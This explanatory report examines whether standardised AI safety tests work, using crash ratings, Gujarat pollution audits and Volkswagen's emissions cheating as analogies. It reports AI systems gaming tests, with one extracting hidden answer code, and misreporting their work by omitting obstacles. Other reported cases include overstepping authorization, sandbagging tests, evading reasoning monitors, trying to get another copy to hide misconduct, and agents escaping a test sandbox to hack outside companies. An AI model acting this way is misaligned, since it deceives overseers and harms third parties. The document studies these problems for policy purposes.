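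The experiment can't show how much each part of the new system contributed, because the researchers introduced them together. Paying auditors for accuracy probably helped, since they reported noticeably higher pollution as soon as it began. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts depend on each other. For example, if factories could still choose their auditors, an auditor would gain from being known as lenient, even with some re-checks.

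Gujarat's regulator approved the reform in 2012 and put it into force in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019). Software now assigns the auditors. India's national audit rules of 2025 also use random assignment, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that the national rules leave gaps in authority and transparency that could undermine the auditors. The evidence from Gujarat covers only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that re-checkers might eventually collude with auditors.

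### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Volkswagen cheated on an official emissions test that was compulsory and highly standardised. A car ran on rollers in a laboratory, following a fixed sequence of speeds, while instruments measured its exhaust. Because the sequence was public and never varied, Volkswagen's engineers could write software to recognise a test from signals such as the car's speed, the position of the steering wheel and how long the engine had been running. The software ran the pollution controls fully during a test and weakened them on the road.

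The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit, paid researchers at West Virginia University to measure diesel cars on American roads with portable instruments. In 2014 the researchers reported that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. A BMW mostly stayed within the limit, so the technology to comply existed. Both Volkswagens passed when California's regulator tested them on rollers.

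Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled the cars in December 2014. California tested the repaired cars, found that they still emitted too much pollution, and joined the federal regulator in threatening to withhold approval for the company's 2016 models. Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that it had used the software. It later pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States and paid $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, in addition to a settlement worth up to $14.7 billion.

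The regulators' power to block sales mattered as much as the road tests. European officials had similar evidence earlier. In 2011 the European Commission's research centre published road tests in which diesel cars emitted, on average, two to four times the legal limits. But European law allowed carmakers to sell cars that passed in the laboratory, and little changed until the American case became public.

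Since September 2017, the European Union has also required manufacturers to test new models on public roads with portable instruments. At first a car could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, and the allowance later fell to about 1.4. A law in force since 2020 also lets the Commission check cars already on sale and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per car. In the United States, the federal regulator told manufacturers within days of exposing Volkswagen that it would add tests they could not predict. Manufacturers could still try to design for the road test's set ranges of temperature and driving style, but a car's software has far more difficulty detecting an unannounced drive than a fixed routine on rollers.

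### When testing changed outcomes

| Case | Who assessed the product or plant | Check outside the official test | Likely cost of a bad result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash ratings | Insurers and government | Records of real crashes | Lost sales | Death risk in frontal crashes 12% lower in good-rated than in poor-rated vehicles |
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | The companies themselves | None in the code | Gentle pressure from other members | No faster improvement than non-members |
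| Gujarat, old system | Auditors whom the factory chose and paid | None | Low, because reports were unreliable | 29% of readings falsely within the limit |
| Gujarat, new system | Randomly assigned auditors with a fixed fee | Surprise re-checks | Closure or loss of power for the worst polluters | About 80% fewer false reports, and lower emissions |
| Diesel cars before 2015 | Mostly the manufacturers, under official rules | None required | Heavy fines, but only if caught | Two Volkswagen models at 5 to 35 times the limit on the road |

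The evidence is strongest for paying testers independently, because the Gujarat study was the only randomised experiment. The money can still come from the industry, as it does at FINRA and in Gujarat, where factories now pay a fixed fee. Testers need protection from losing work after an honest report. The White House Accord on AI doesn't provide that protection, since each company hires its own auditor, as factories did in Gujarat before the reform.

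A bad result also has to hurt the company. Bad crash ratings hurt carmakers even without legal penalties, because car buyers want to protect themselves and their families. People who buy chemicals or cloth seldom live beside the factory, so they have less reason to punish a polluter. Catastrophic risk from AI is more like pollution, since most of the victims would not be the developer's customers. Consumer ratings alone are therefore unlikely to be enough, and an AI testing scheme probably needs penalties like those the worst polluters in Gujarat feared.

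Checks outside the official test exposed both Volkswagen's software and the SUVs with only one strong side. The manufacturers had learned what the testers would do, and met the standard without providing the safety it was supposed to measure. AI developers could do the same if a test used a fixed set of questions. This might happen even if they didn't intend it, because some AI systems can recognise a test without being programmed to.

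Testers also need data on real harm, so that they know when a test has stopped being useful. IIHS added the small-overlap test because crash records showed how people were still dying in cars with good ratings. Responsible Care tracked management practices, and a company could adopt all of them without reducing its emissions. King and Lenox could discover this only because a separate federal law made factories report their emissions, and they thought such a study would be almost impossible in many other industries.

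Four cases can't prove that all of these conditions are necessary, especially when they are well known because they succeeded or failed so clearly. But they make it hard to argue that wide adoption is enough. Responsible Care failed despite reaching 45 countries, and the diesel emissions test failed even though every new diesel car had to take it.

### Where AI is different

Crash testers can learn from thousands of deaths, but AI testers have no comparable record of catastrophes. If researchers compare two equally large groups of drivers in similar crashes, and one group's death rate is 12 per cent lower, they need about 470 deaths in each group for the difference to be statistically significant. With about n deaths in each group, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio between the rates is roughly √(2/n), and the difference in logarithms, 0.128, must exceed 1.96 × √(2/n). Around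 40,000 people die on American roads each year, so crash researchers can eventually collect enough cases.

Testers can't wait for hundreds of AI catastrophes to find out which test score predicts them, so they have to rely on smaller incidents and on substitutes for the real danger, like the harmless procedures in the 200-volunteer trial. These are useful, but rare disasters may have different causes from common accidents. An AI test with the right questions, honest testers and strict penalties could therefore still have the wrong threshold.

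AI also changes much faster than cars or factories. IIHS started the small-overlap test in 2012 and published its study of deaths in 2023. The Gujarat experiment took two years. Frontier developers replace their models within months, so a study as long as either would describe systems that hardly anyone still used. Testers would have to act on early, uncertain evidence, which developers could dispute more easily. One advantage of this speed is that a developer can retrain a model or add a filter much sooner than a manufacturer can redesign a car.

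AI can also cause harm earlier than a car can. A prototype car in a laboratory can't kill anyone on a public road, so a test before sale comes early enough. Thieves could steal an AI model before its release, or the model could do damage while the developer is still training it or using it internally. A factory is a better comparison because it pollutes during production, which is when Gujarat's auditors visit, three times a year. An AI scheme that copied crash tests and examined only finished products would miss these earlier risks.

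## Can today's tests detect the dangers that matter?

Today's tests can show that a model has some dangerous skills, but they can't reliably show that it lacks them. They are also poor predictors of how a model will behave when nobody is testing it. Testers have no record of catastrophes to check scores against, so they need other ways to work out whether a test measures what it is meant to measure.

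### Construct validity

Psychologists call this property construct validity. A construct is something nobody can measure directly, such as intelligence or honesty, and a test has construct validity if its score is good evidence of it. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses mathematics benchmarks to explain two of the usual checks. If several benchmarks measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the others (convergent validity). The scores should also differ from scores on tests of unrelated abilities (discriminant validity). Researchers can also check predictive validity, which is whether a score predicts later performance, as good crash ratings predict fewer deaths.

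Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, looked for evidence of construct validity in 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences. Their 29 expert reviewers found a weakness in nearly every one:

- About 78 per cent of the papers defined what they were measuring, but 47.8 per cent of those definitions covered contested ideas, such as "harmlessness".
- Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.
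- Only 16 per cent of the papers gave margins of error or used statistical tests to compare models.
- Only 53.4 per cent offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it claimed to.

Many benchmark builders also used whatever questions were easiest to get. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. The questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score wouldn't predict how well it handles larger numbers.

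The review covers published academic benchmarks and excludes tests that companies release without peer review, so it is only indirect evidence about the tests in system cards. Some of the judgements were subjective. When two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Safety scores that track general ability

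Some tests described as safety tests mostly measure how capable a model is. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Safetywashing* by comparing models' scores on such tests with their general capability. To measure capability, they took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary capability benchmarks and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination that best captured the differences between models. This combination gave each model a single capability score and accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation.

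They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. When there are no ties, Spearman's rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. It is 1 if the rankings match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. If five models have the same order on both tests except that the last two swap places, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.9. Ren and colleagues give the figures as percentages and treat anything below 40 as low. In the table, a higher score on each test means a safer model.

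| Test | What it covers | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, for research on supervising advanced AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| ANLI | Language questions that fooled earlier models | 81.5% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, for research on supervising advanced AI | 77.7% |
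| Discrim-Eval | Bias in decisions about people | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Social stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Three jailbreak tests | Resisting attempts to get around refusals | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply agreeing with the user | −66.8% |
| Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, biology | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues found that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks they studied closely followed general capability. A company could therefore raise its TruthfulQA score by training a larger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety, a practice they call "safetywashing". Instructions from a test's creators don't prevent this. The bias test BBQ uses ambiguous questions to reveal bias and includes unambiguous ones for comparison, but Google DeepMind still reported results on the unambiguous questions as a measure of safety.

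The weapons benchmark's strong negative correlation is less of a problem, because it reflects a real tendency for models with more general knowledge to know more that could help an attacker. But the benchmark ranks models in much the same order as ordinary tests do, so its scores add little information about weapons in particular. This may be less true of today's leading models, because the study's models ranged from tiny to fairly large, and a wide range makes a strong correlation easier to find.

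Researchers have since found similar problems in tests of AI agents. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads a record of an agent's actions and judges whether they were unsafe. The headline score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" answers that are correct. Since 52.7 per cent of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" catches all of them and is right 52.7 per cent of the time, which gives it an F1 of 0.69 (2 × 0.527 / 1.527). Five of the 21 models with usable answers scored lower, even though all five had some ability to tell safe records from unsafe ones.

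The three benchmarks that most models completed also ranked the same 18 models differently. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, was the safest on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. But it was second worst on InjecAgent, which measures whether an agent resists instructions planted by an attacker. AgentHarm's score doesn't separate refusing a task from failing at it, so a weak model could look safe because it is incompetent.

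Wang and colleagues expected some disagreement, because the benchmarks cover different behaviours. It would be a mistake to treat any one of them as a measure of an agent's overall safety. They also found that comparing only a few models can mislead. With seven models, scores on R-Judge and AgentHarm seemed to be negatively correlated (−0.64), but with 18 the correlation almost vanished (+0.02). A regulator comparing one model from each leading developer would have a sample of about seven.

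### From biology questions to the laboratory

Biology offers the best chance to compare test results with something closer to the real danger. By mid-2025 the leading models were beating human experts on several sets of biology questions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models of that generation could help beginners do hands-on laboratory work.

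One study recruited 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks' practical experience of the main techniques. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks, the volunteers had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that represented steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had goals but no instructions, and the assessors didn't know which group each volunteer was in.

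On the main measure, completing all three core tasks, four people with language models succeeded (5.2 per cent), compared with five people without them (6.6 per cent). The models may still have helped a little. In cell culture, 68.8 per cent of the language-model group succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the others, though the gap narrowly missed statistical significance. People with the models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks suggested that a language model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

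The trial was too small to settle the question, because so few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 and 40.4 per cent. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

How worrying the result looks depends on whether the danger line is set in percentage points or as a multiple of the success rate. The hypothetical trial described earlier set its line at 20 percentage points. The difference in the real trial was −1.4 points, with a margin of roughly 7.5 points either way, so the models would pass easily. If the line had been a doubling of the success rate, the real trial could not have given an answer, because its range for the main measure runs up to 2.62 times. A percentage-point rule is lenient when a task is so hard that hardly anyone succeeds, but doubling a very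 small chance of success could still matter if the outcome is a pandemic.

The question sets and the trial measure different things. A question set shows whether a model can give good advice when an expert words the question, and testers can run it on every new model within days. It can't show whether a beginner would ask the right question, notice a wrong answer or have the manual skill to follow a correct one. In the trial, models often gave incorrect genetic sequences and reagents for the cloning task, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

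The trial shows what these beginners achieved with these models in eight weeks. It provides little evidence of what a trained biologist would gain, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate. Participants also didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which would make a real attempt harder. Above all, the models date from mid-2025. The laboratory work ended in August, the results came out the following February, and developers have released much more capable models since then. The 5.2 per cent figure therefore can't show that a model released in late 2026 is safe. Evaluators could sensibly combine the two methods by screening every model with questions and running a trial on those that score highly.

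### The ceiling on METR's time horizon

Models can also exceed the range that a well-designed shared test can measure. METR's time horizon is probably the best example, because it is meant to compare models from different developers using a fixed method. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 per cent horizon as the length of task that an AI agent is predicted to complete in half of its attempts. Length is measured by how long a skilled human takes. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how difficult the tasks are rather than how long the agent works alone. Agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people.

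METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. Each AI agent then tries each task several times. METR fits a curve to the results, which in simplified form is

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50 per cent horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and β is 1, the agent should succeed on 80 per cent of three-hour tasks, 50 per cent of 12-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 48-hour tasks.

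The estimate becomes unreliable when a model can do most of the longest tasks, because little data remains to show where its success rate falls to 50%. METR (2026) explained in March that the set has only about 230 tasks, none of which takes a human more than 30 hours. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

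Near this ceiling, small changes in method have large effects on the estimate. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on all the tasks but only about seven on the private ones. METR also recalculated the estimate as if the model had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. The estimate fell to nine hours, even though this hypothetical model was better than the real one. It fell because removing failures on very easy tasks made the curve steeper, which moved the 50 per cent point to shorter tasks.

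OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol caused a different problem in June by cheating, either exploiting faults in the tests or using methods that the task ruled out. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. METR's estimate of the model's ability depended almost entirely on how it scored those attempts.

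| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. A legal limit of 40 hours would have permitted the model under the first method but not under the other two. Counting cheating as failure seems reasonable, because cheating doesn't prove that the model could have solved the task. But the model might have been able to solve it honestly, so the standard method could give too low a figure.

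METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. It based this on OpenAI's results from other benchmarks and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which suggested the model was not far ahead of its rivals. The conclusion may well be right, but the standardised test contributed little to it.

### When a weak setup hides an ability

Testers can also underestimate a model by giving it too little help, which they call under-elicitation. An AI agent works through a program called a harness, which gives it tools, tracks its progress and lets it retry failed steps. If the harness is poor or the budget is small, the agent may fail at something a determined user could get it to do.

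OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports a recent test by the UK AI Security Institute. On a simulated network for testing hacking skills, the institute raised the amount of text that models could process from 10 million to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text). Performance improved by up to 59 per cent and was still rising at the largest budget. The score therefore shows what the models achieved with that budget, and they could be capable of much more.

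A low success rate can also hide a danger. If an agent succeeds at an attack in 5 per cent of independent attempts, someone who can afford 50 attempts has a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI recommends reporting the expected cost of a success as well as the success rate, since an attacker with a large budget may not mind many failures.

Standardised tests that use the same harness and budget for every model make the comparison fair, but they may under-elicit a model that needs features the harness lacks. Tailoring the setup to each model gives a better estimate of its full ability but makes scores harder to compare. OpenAI accepts that building the best setup for every model and task is currently impractical.

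A regulator could ask for two test setups, a common one for ranking models and a tailored one for deciding whether any of them is dangerous. The tailored setup would have to be as good as one a capable attacker could build. OpenAI suggests its own open-source program, Codex CLI, as a possible common harness. Rivals might reasonably want evidence that it doesn't favour OpenAI's models.

### Models that recognise a test

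A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which concluded that models now distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly.

Test awareness matters most for tests of behaviour. If a model behaves honestly when it knows it is being tested, testers learn much less about how it acts elsewhere. A model that completes a hacking challenge has shown that it can hack, even if it knows the challenge is a test. Awareness can still spoil a capability test if the model deliberately does badly, which researchers call sandbagging.

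According to OpenAI, Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would sandbag, or deliberately underperform, when led to believe that a high score might cause its developer to remove the ability being tested or block the model's release. GPT-5.5 still answered correctly, which is reassuring. But in 52 per cent of the samples, its written reasoning showed at least moderate signs of awareness that this was an alignment test, compared with none in versions without the threat. The model might have been honest because it is generally honest, or because it knew that testers were checking for dishonesty.

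METR saw similar signs in GPT-5.6 Sol, which reasoned about the test environment. OpenAI also told METR about incidents during its own use of the model, including some in which the model tried to get another copy to hide evidence of misconduct. METR took some comfort from this, because a company that catches clumsy misbehaviour would probably also catch something worse. It would worry more if the next model misbehaved much less, since training might have taught it to avoid detection.

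METR believes no test before release could settle which explanation was right, because outsiders would need deep access to the company's internal systems. It has therefore started to recommend looking beyond the model itself, and now proposes that developers provide evidence about misconduct by their internal AI agents, whether those agents could do serious harm without being caught, and how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. This evidence would be harder to standardise than a set of questions, but months of ordinary work would be harder for a model to fake than a short test.

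### Evaluators' own views

People who test AI models are cautious about what the results mean. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control, said it was very difficult to learn much from results beyond the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel of Stanford thought evaluations were becoming less accurate as researchers moved from single models to agents and then groups of agents, because each step adds more reasons for the results to vary.

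Conrad Stosz, who chairs an industry group called the AI Evaluator Forum, considers test results among the best evidence the industry has. Mallen thinks there is fairly strong evidence that when current models cheat, they are not pursuing a long-term goal. That is a substantial finding about one of the most serious risks, though it applies only to current models.

Lack of time makes several of these problems worse. SecureBio, which tests models' biological capabilities, agreed to examine OpenAI's Astra model for five business days before release but got four, and it reduced the scope of its work. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that outside testers often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. With so little time, testers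 are less likely to find the best harness for a model, so a low score is weaker evidence of safety.

Evaluators inside a company would have more time. Anthropic announced in mid-September that staff from the consulting firm Accenture would have access similar to that of Anthropic's own employees. NPR pointed out that Accenture also promotes Anthropic's AI tools to companies as a business partner, which gives Accenture a reason to avoid upsetting Anthropic.

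### Standardising now or waiting

One argument for standardising now is that if evaluation gets harder as AI systems become more complex, waiting for the science to mature could mean waiting indefinitely while companies keep releasing models. Common tests would let outsiders compare those models and put pressure on the worst performers to improve, as crash ratings did with carmakers. Shared use also exposes a test's faults. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that letting others repeat an evaluation is the normal way to find and correct distorted measurements. They would have NeurIPS phase in a requirement to allow this, starting with a list of each paper's safety claims and the evidence needed to check them.

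Comparisons can also remain useful despite errors that would make a fixed limit unreliable. When METR changed its tasks in January 2026 and measured models again, it found that the horizon had still doubled about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019 (METR, 2026). In March it corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent but made little difference to the overall trend. The same correction could have moved a model from 12 hours to 9.6, making an illegal model legal under a law that set the limit at 10.

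The main argument for waiting is that official tests attract effort to beat them. Bean and colleagues point out that this can happen even if every developer acts in good faith, because researchers keep the techniques that raise scores on a popular benchmark, and those techniques gradually become too specific to it. Ren and colleagues add that if a popular safety test tracks capability, companies will be tempted to improve their scores simply by building more capable models.

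A company would want a low score on a dangerous-capability test, and could get one by training its model to forget the tested facts while leaving similar knowledge intact. For a behaviour test, it could train the model to act well in situations that resemble the test, which might make the model better at noticing when it is being watched. Either way, the official result would make the model look safer than it is. A bad compulsory test could therefore be worse than no test if it led a regulator to stop looking for dangers.

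These arguments apply more strongly to some parts of a standard than to others. Rules on reporting and access can come first. OpenAI's list for future standards, which overlaps with the STREAM criteria, includes the budget and how evaluators checked for cheating, refusals and test awareness. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic evaluations in applied fields, also calls for standard reporting of model versions and elicitation methods. Requiring these details would make bad tests easier to spot, with little risk of locking one in.

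Shared capability tests are worth introducing now, provided that a technical body can update them and regulators don't treat a low score as clearance for release. Tests of honesty and obedience are the least ready for a legal pass mark, because nobody yet has a reliable way to tell a model that behaves well from one that does so only when it detects a test.

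## Do developers change course when a test finds danger?

Developers sometimes add safeguards, restrict a model or delay its release after a bad test result, but they rarely say in public that an outsider's test was the reason. Most of the known training pauses of 2026 began after AI agents escaped from a test or training environment. OpenAI also cancelled one model's release because of its own tests, before any customer had used the model.

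### The Belfer Center's count

Stephen Casper and three colleagues counted companies' responses to outside evaluators in the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published on 18 November 2026. They gathered 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had released between March 2023 and August 2026. These contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models, which the team narrowed down in steps:

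- 211 findings were adverse. Each was an empirical result about a model or developer that the team could identify, and described something that might be a credible safety hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks.
- 179 of the 211 also met criteria for significant risk that the team had set in advance.
- 154 of the 179, or 86.0 per cent, had no specific and proportionate response that the company had documented in public. The other 25 did.

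A company counted as having responded only if it made a specific change, such as altering the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access, and publicly and explicitly attributed that change to the finding. Suppose an evaluator shows that a chatbot gives dangerous virology advice when asked in Welsh. The company would count as having responded if it announced a new filter for Welsh requests and credited the evaluator. It would not count if it added the same filter but said only that it had "improved biological safeguards", or if it only thanked the evaluator and promised to look into the problem.

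Casper's team used the developers' own frameworks to decide what was hazardous, so a company can't easily object that outsiders invented the danger. But deciding whether a response is proportionate takes judgement, and another team might have judged some responses differently. The 86 per cent also applies only to the 179 most serious findings. Most of the 1,120 were not adverse results traceable to a particular developer.

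Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action. Evaluators' findings therefore reach governments fairly often but rarely lead to orders that developers must obey.

### Why a fix can leave no trace

The study could count only the fixes that companies publicised, so it can't show that they ignored the other 86 per cent of serious findings. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told NPR that developers test a model, fix it and test it again before deciding whether to release it. If an evaluator finds a fault during that cycle, the public may see only the repaired model. A company might also keep quiet about a fix because describing it would show attackers what to try on older models or on a rival's.

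The study counts a response only if the company both acted on a finding and gave credit for it, so its 14 per cent figure does not show how often companies acted. They may have acted on every finding and given credit for 14 per cent of those actions, acted on half and given credit for 28 per cent, or acted on only 14 per cent and always given credit.

The count excludes findings that were never published. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that some reporting agreements let a developer keep adverse findings from the public. Developers may have handled those findings better or worse than the published ones.

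Casper and colleagues conclude more narrowly that there is little public evidence of developers consistently responding in ways that outsiders can attribute and verify. This is still a serious problem for any scheme based on testing, because a regulator can't check a fix it doesn't know about, and a rival deciding whether to accept the same limit can't be reassured by one.

The team recommends formal rules for response and follow-up, like those in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. For example, when the National Transportation Safety Board recommends a safety measure to the US Department of Transportation, the department must by law reply within 90 days and explain any refusal. A similar duty on AI developers would let researchers distinguish a developer that refused to fix a problem from one that fixed it without saying so, though it wouldn't force developers to fix anything.

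### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI's decisions about its Astra models are better documented. Under the April 2025 version of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, a model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development.

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical capability threshold for cybersecurity. It paused internal work on the model unless that work met stricter controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. This is probably the clearest case of a capability threshold limiting what a developer did internally. OpenAI also acted while the evidence was uncertain, though it could easily have argued for waiting.

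OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and began releasing GPT-6 Astra two days later. Only a small group of testers would get its full hacking abilities, according to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. The version for ordinary customers refuses advanced hacking requests.

Under OpenAI's framework, a model rated "Critical" needs stronger safeguards but can still be released, and OpenAI decides whether the safeguards are strong enough. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August, between the first warning about Astra and its launch, that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. A policy written for weaker models may well need revision, and the timing doesn't show that OpenAI relaxed a rule to release Astra. But OpenAI rated the model, approved the safeguards and edited the rules, so outsiders had no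 independent standard for judging the decision to launch Astra.

OpenAI handled a more specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, in much the same way in November. The model helped researchers write working attacks for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Of those flaws, 588 were previously unknown. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reported that OpenAI rated the model Critical and at first offered it only to selected security companies and other defenders, with continuous monitoring.

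One of OpenAI's tests gives a model a tempting chance to go beyond its instructions. GPT-6 Cyber stayed within bounds 99.93 per cent of the time, compared with 94.49 per cent for GPT-5.6 Cyber, so it overstepped about once in 1,400 attempts instead of once in 18. That is a large improvement if the test resembles real use. At the new rate, a model would still overstep about 70 times in 100,000 such situations.

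Restricting access to a model costs OpenAI less than withholding it would, because defenders are the customers most likely to pay for its hacking capabilities. How well the restriction works depends on OpenAI's safeguards and on nobody stealing the model.

### The release that tests stopped

OpenAI had planned to release an update, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but withdrew it at the end of September. Hale (2026), in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, presented the withdrawal as a response to security concerns. OpenAI explained more specifically that the model had fallen short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it told users about the work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

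Here internal tests of behaviour stopped a release even though the model had not been involved in any accident. OpenAI was competing closely with Anthropic and could have lost customers because of the delay. A bad result on such tests is more informative than a good one, which is only weak evidence of safety. If a model oversteps its instructions while testers are watching, they have good reason to expect it to do the same elsewhere.

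OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold the model back. A business that lets an AI agent work on its files doesn't want the agent to take unauthorised actions or describe them misleadingly. The decision is therefore weak evidence about what OpenAI would do if a model pleased its customers but could help someone make a biological weapon.

OpenAI kept part of the 6.1 generation. On 26 October it published a system card for a sibling model, GPT-6.1 Terra, as an *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The addendum lists tests of whether the model respects warnings, ignores a planted opportunity to cheat and avoids deceiving users.

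OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, the replacement for the shelved model, on 17 November, about seven weeks after the withdrawal, and published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) the same day. The blogger thezvi quotes the card's main results in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. GPT-6.2 Astra and a companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol, did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. That resembles one of the faults OpenAI gave as a reason for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. Because the comparison is with GPT-6 Astra rather than GPT-6.1 Astra, it doesn't show how much of the fault OpenAI had repaired.

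The GPT-6.2 card also contains an ordinary example of a test leading to a fix. OpenAI found that the models had become worse at resisting jailbreaks, so it adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. thezvi calls this a partial remedy. Developers probably make changes like this often during development, and outsiders would miss them if the company didn't mention them.

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra despite other worrying results. The model showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests it was better at getting past monitors that read its written reasoning. It was also the first model OpenAI had released with a High rating for AI self-improvement, and the company increased its monitoring in response. thezvi credits OpenAI with reporting these results plainly but doubts that the precautions would be enough in the cases that matter most. OpenAI evidently thought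 they were enough for this model, though the quoted results don't include a score that would have changed its decision.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The pauses of July and August followed an incident that began during a test. OpenAI was testing how well a large group of AI agents could hack, in an isolated computing environment and with their usual safeguards off. The agents exploited a software flaw to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that they also hacked four other services.

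METR's August investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The agents' main aim seems to have been to understand how the evaluation would score them. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit had six days on site in total and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records. The investigators warned that the agents they used for this analysis had much worse judgement than human researchers.

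The evaluation's score did not alert OpenAI. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI later acknowledged in its technical report that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

OpenAI then stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code. For two weeks, it also paused some reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, on the latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold longer, until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. The company said the new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

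Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported that the two-week pause followed both the attack and early evidence that Astra might be Critical. OpenAI might have paused for either reason alone, so we can't tell from this episode how much the test result contributed.

Similar accidents happened in other companies' tests. On 29 July the evaluation company Irregular told OpenAI that a mistake in its setup had given OpenAI's models access to the public internet. A fictional target in one hacking exercise happened to share its name with a real website. A day later Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.

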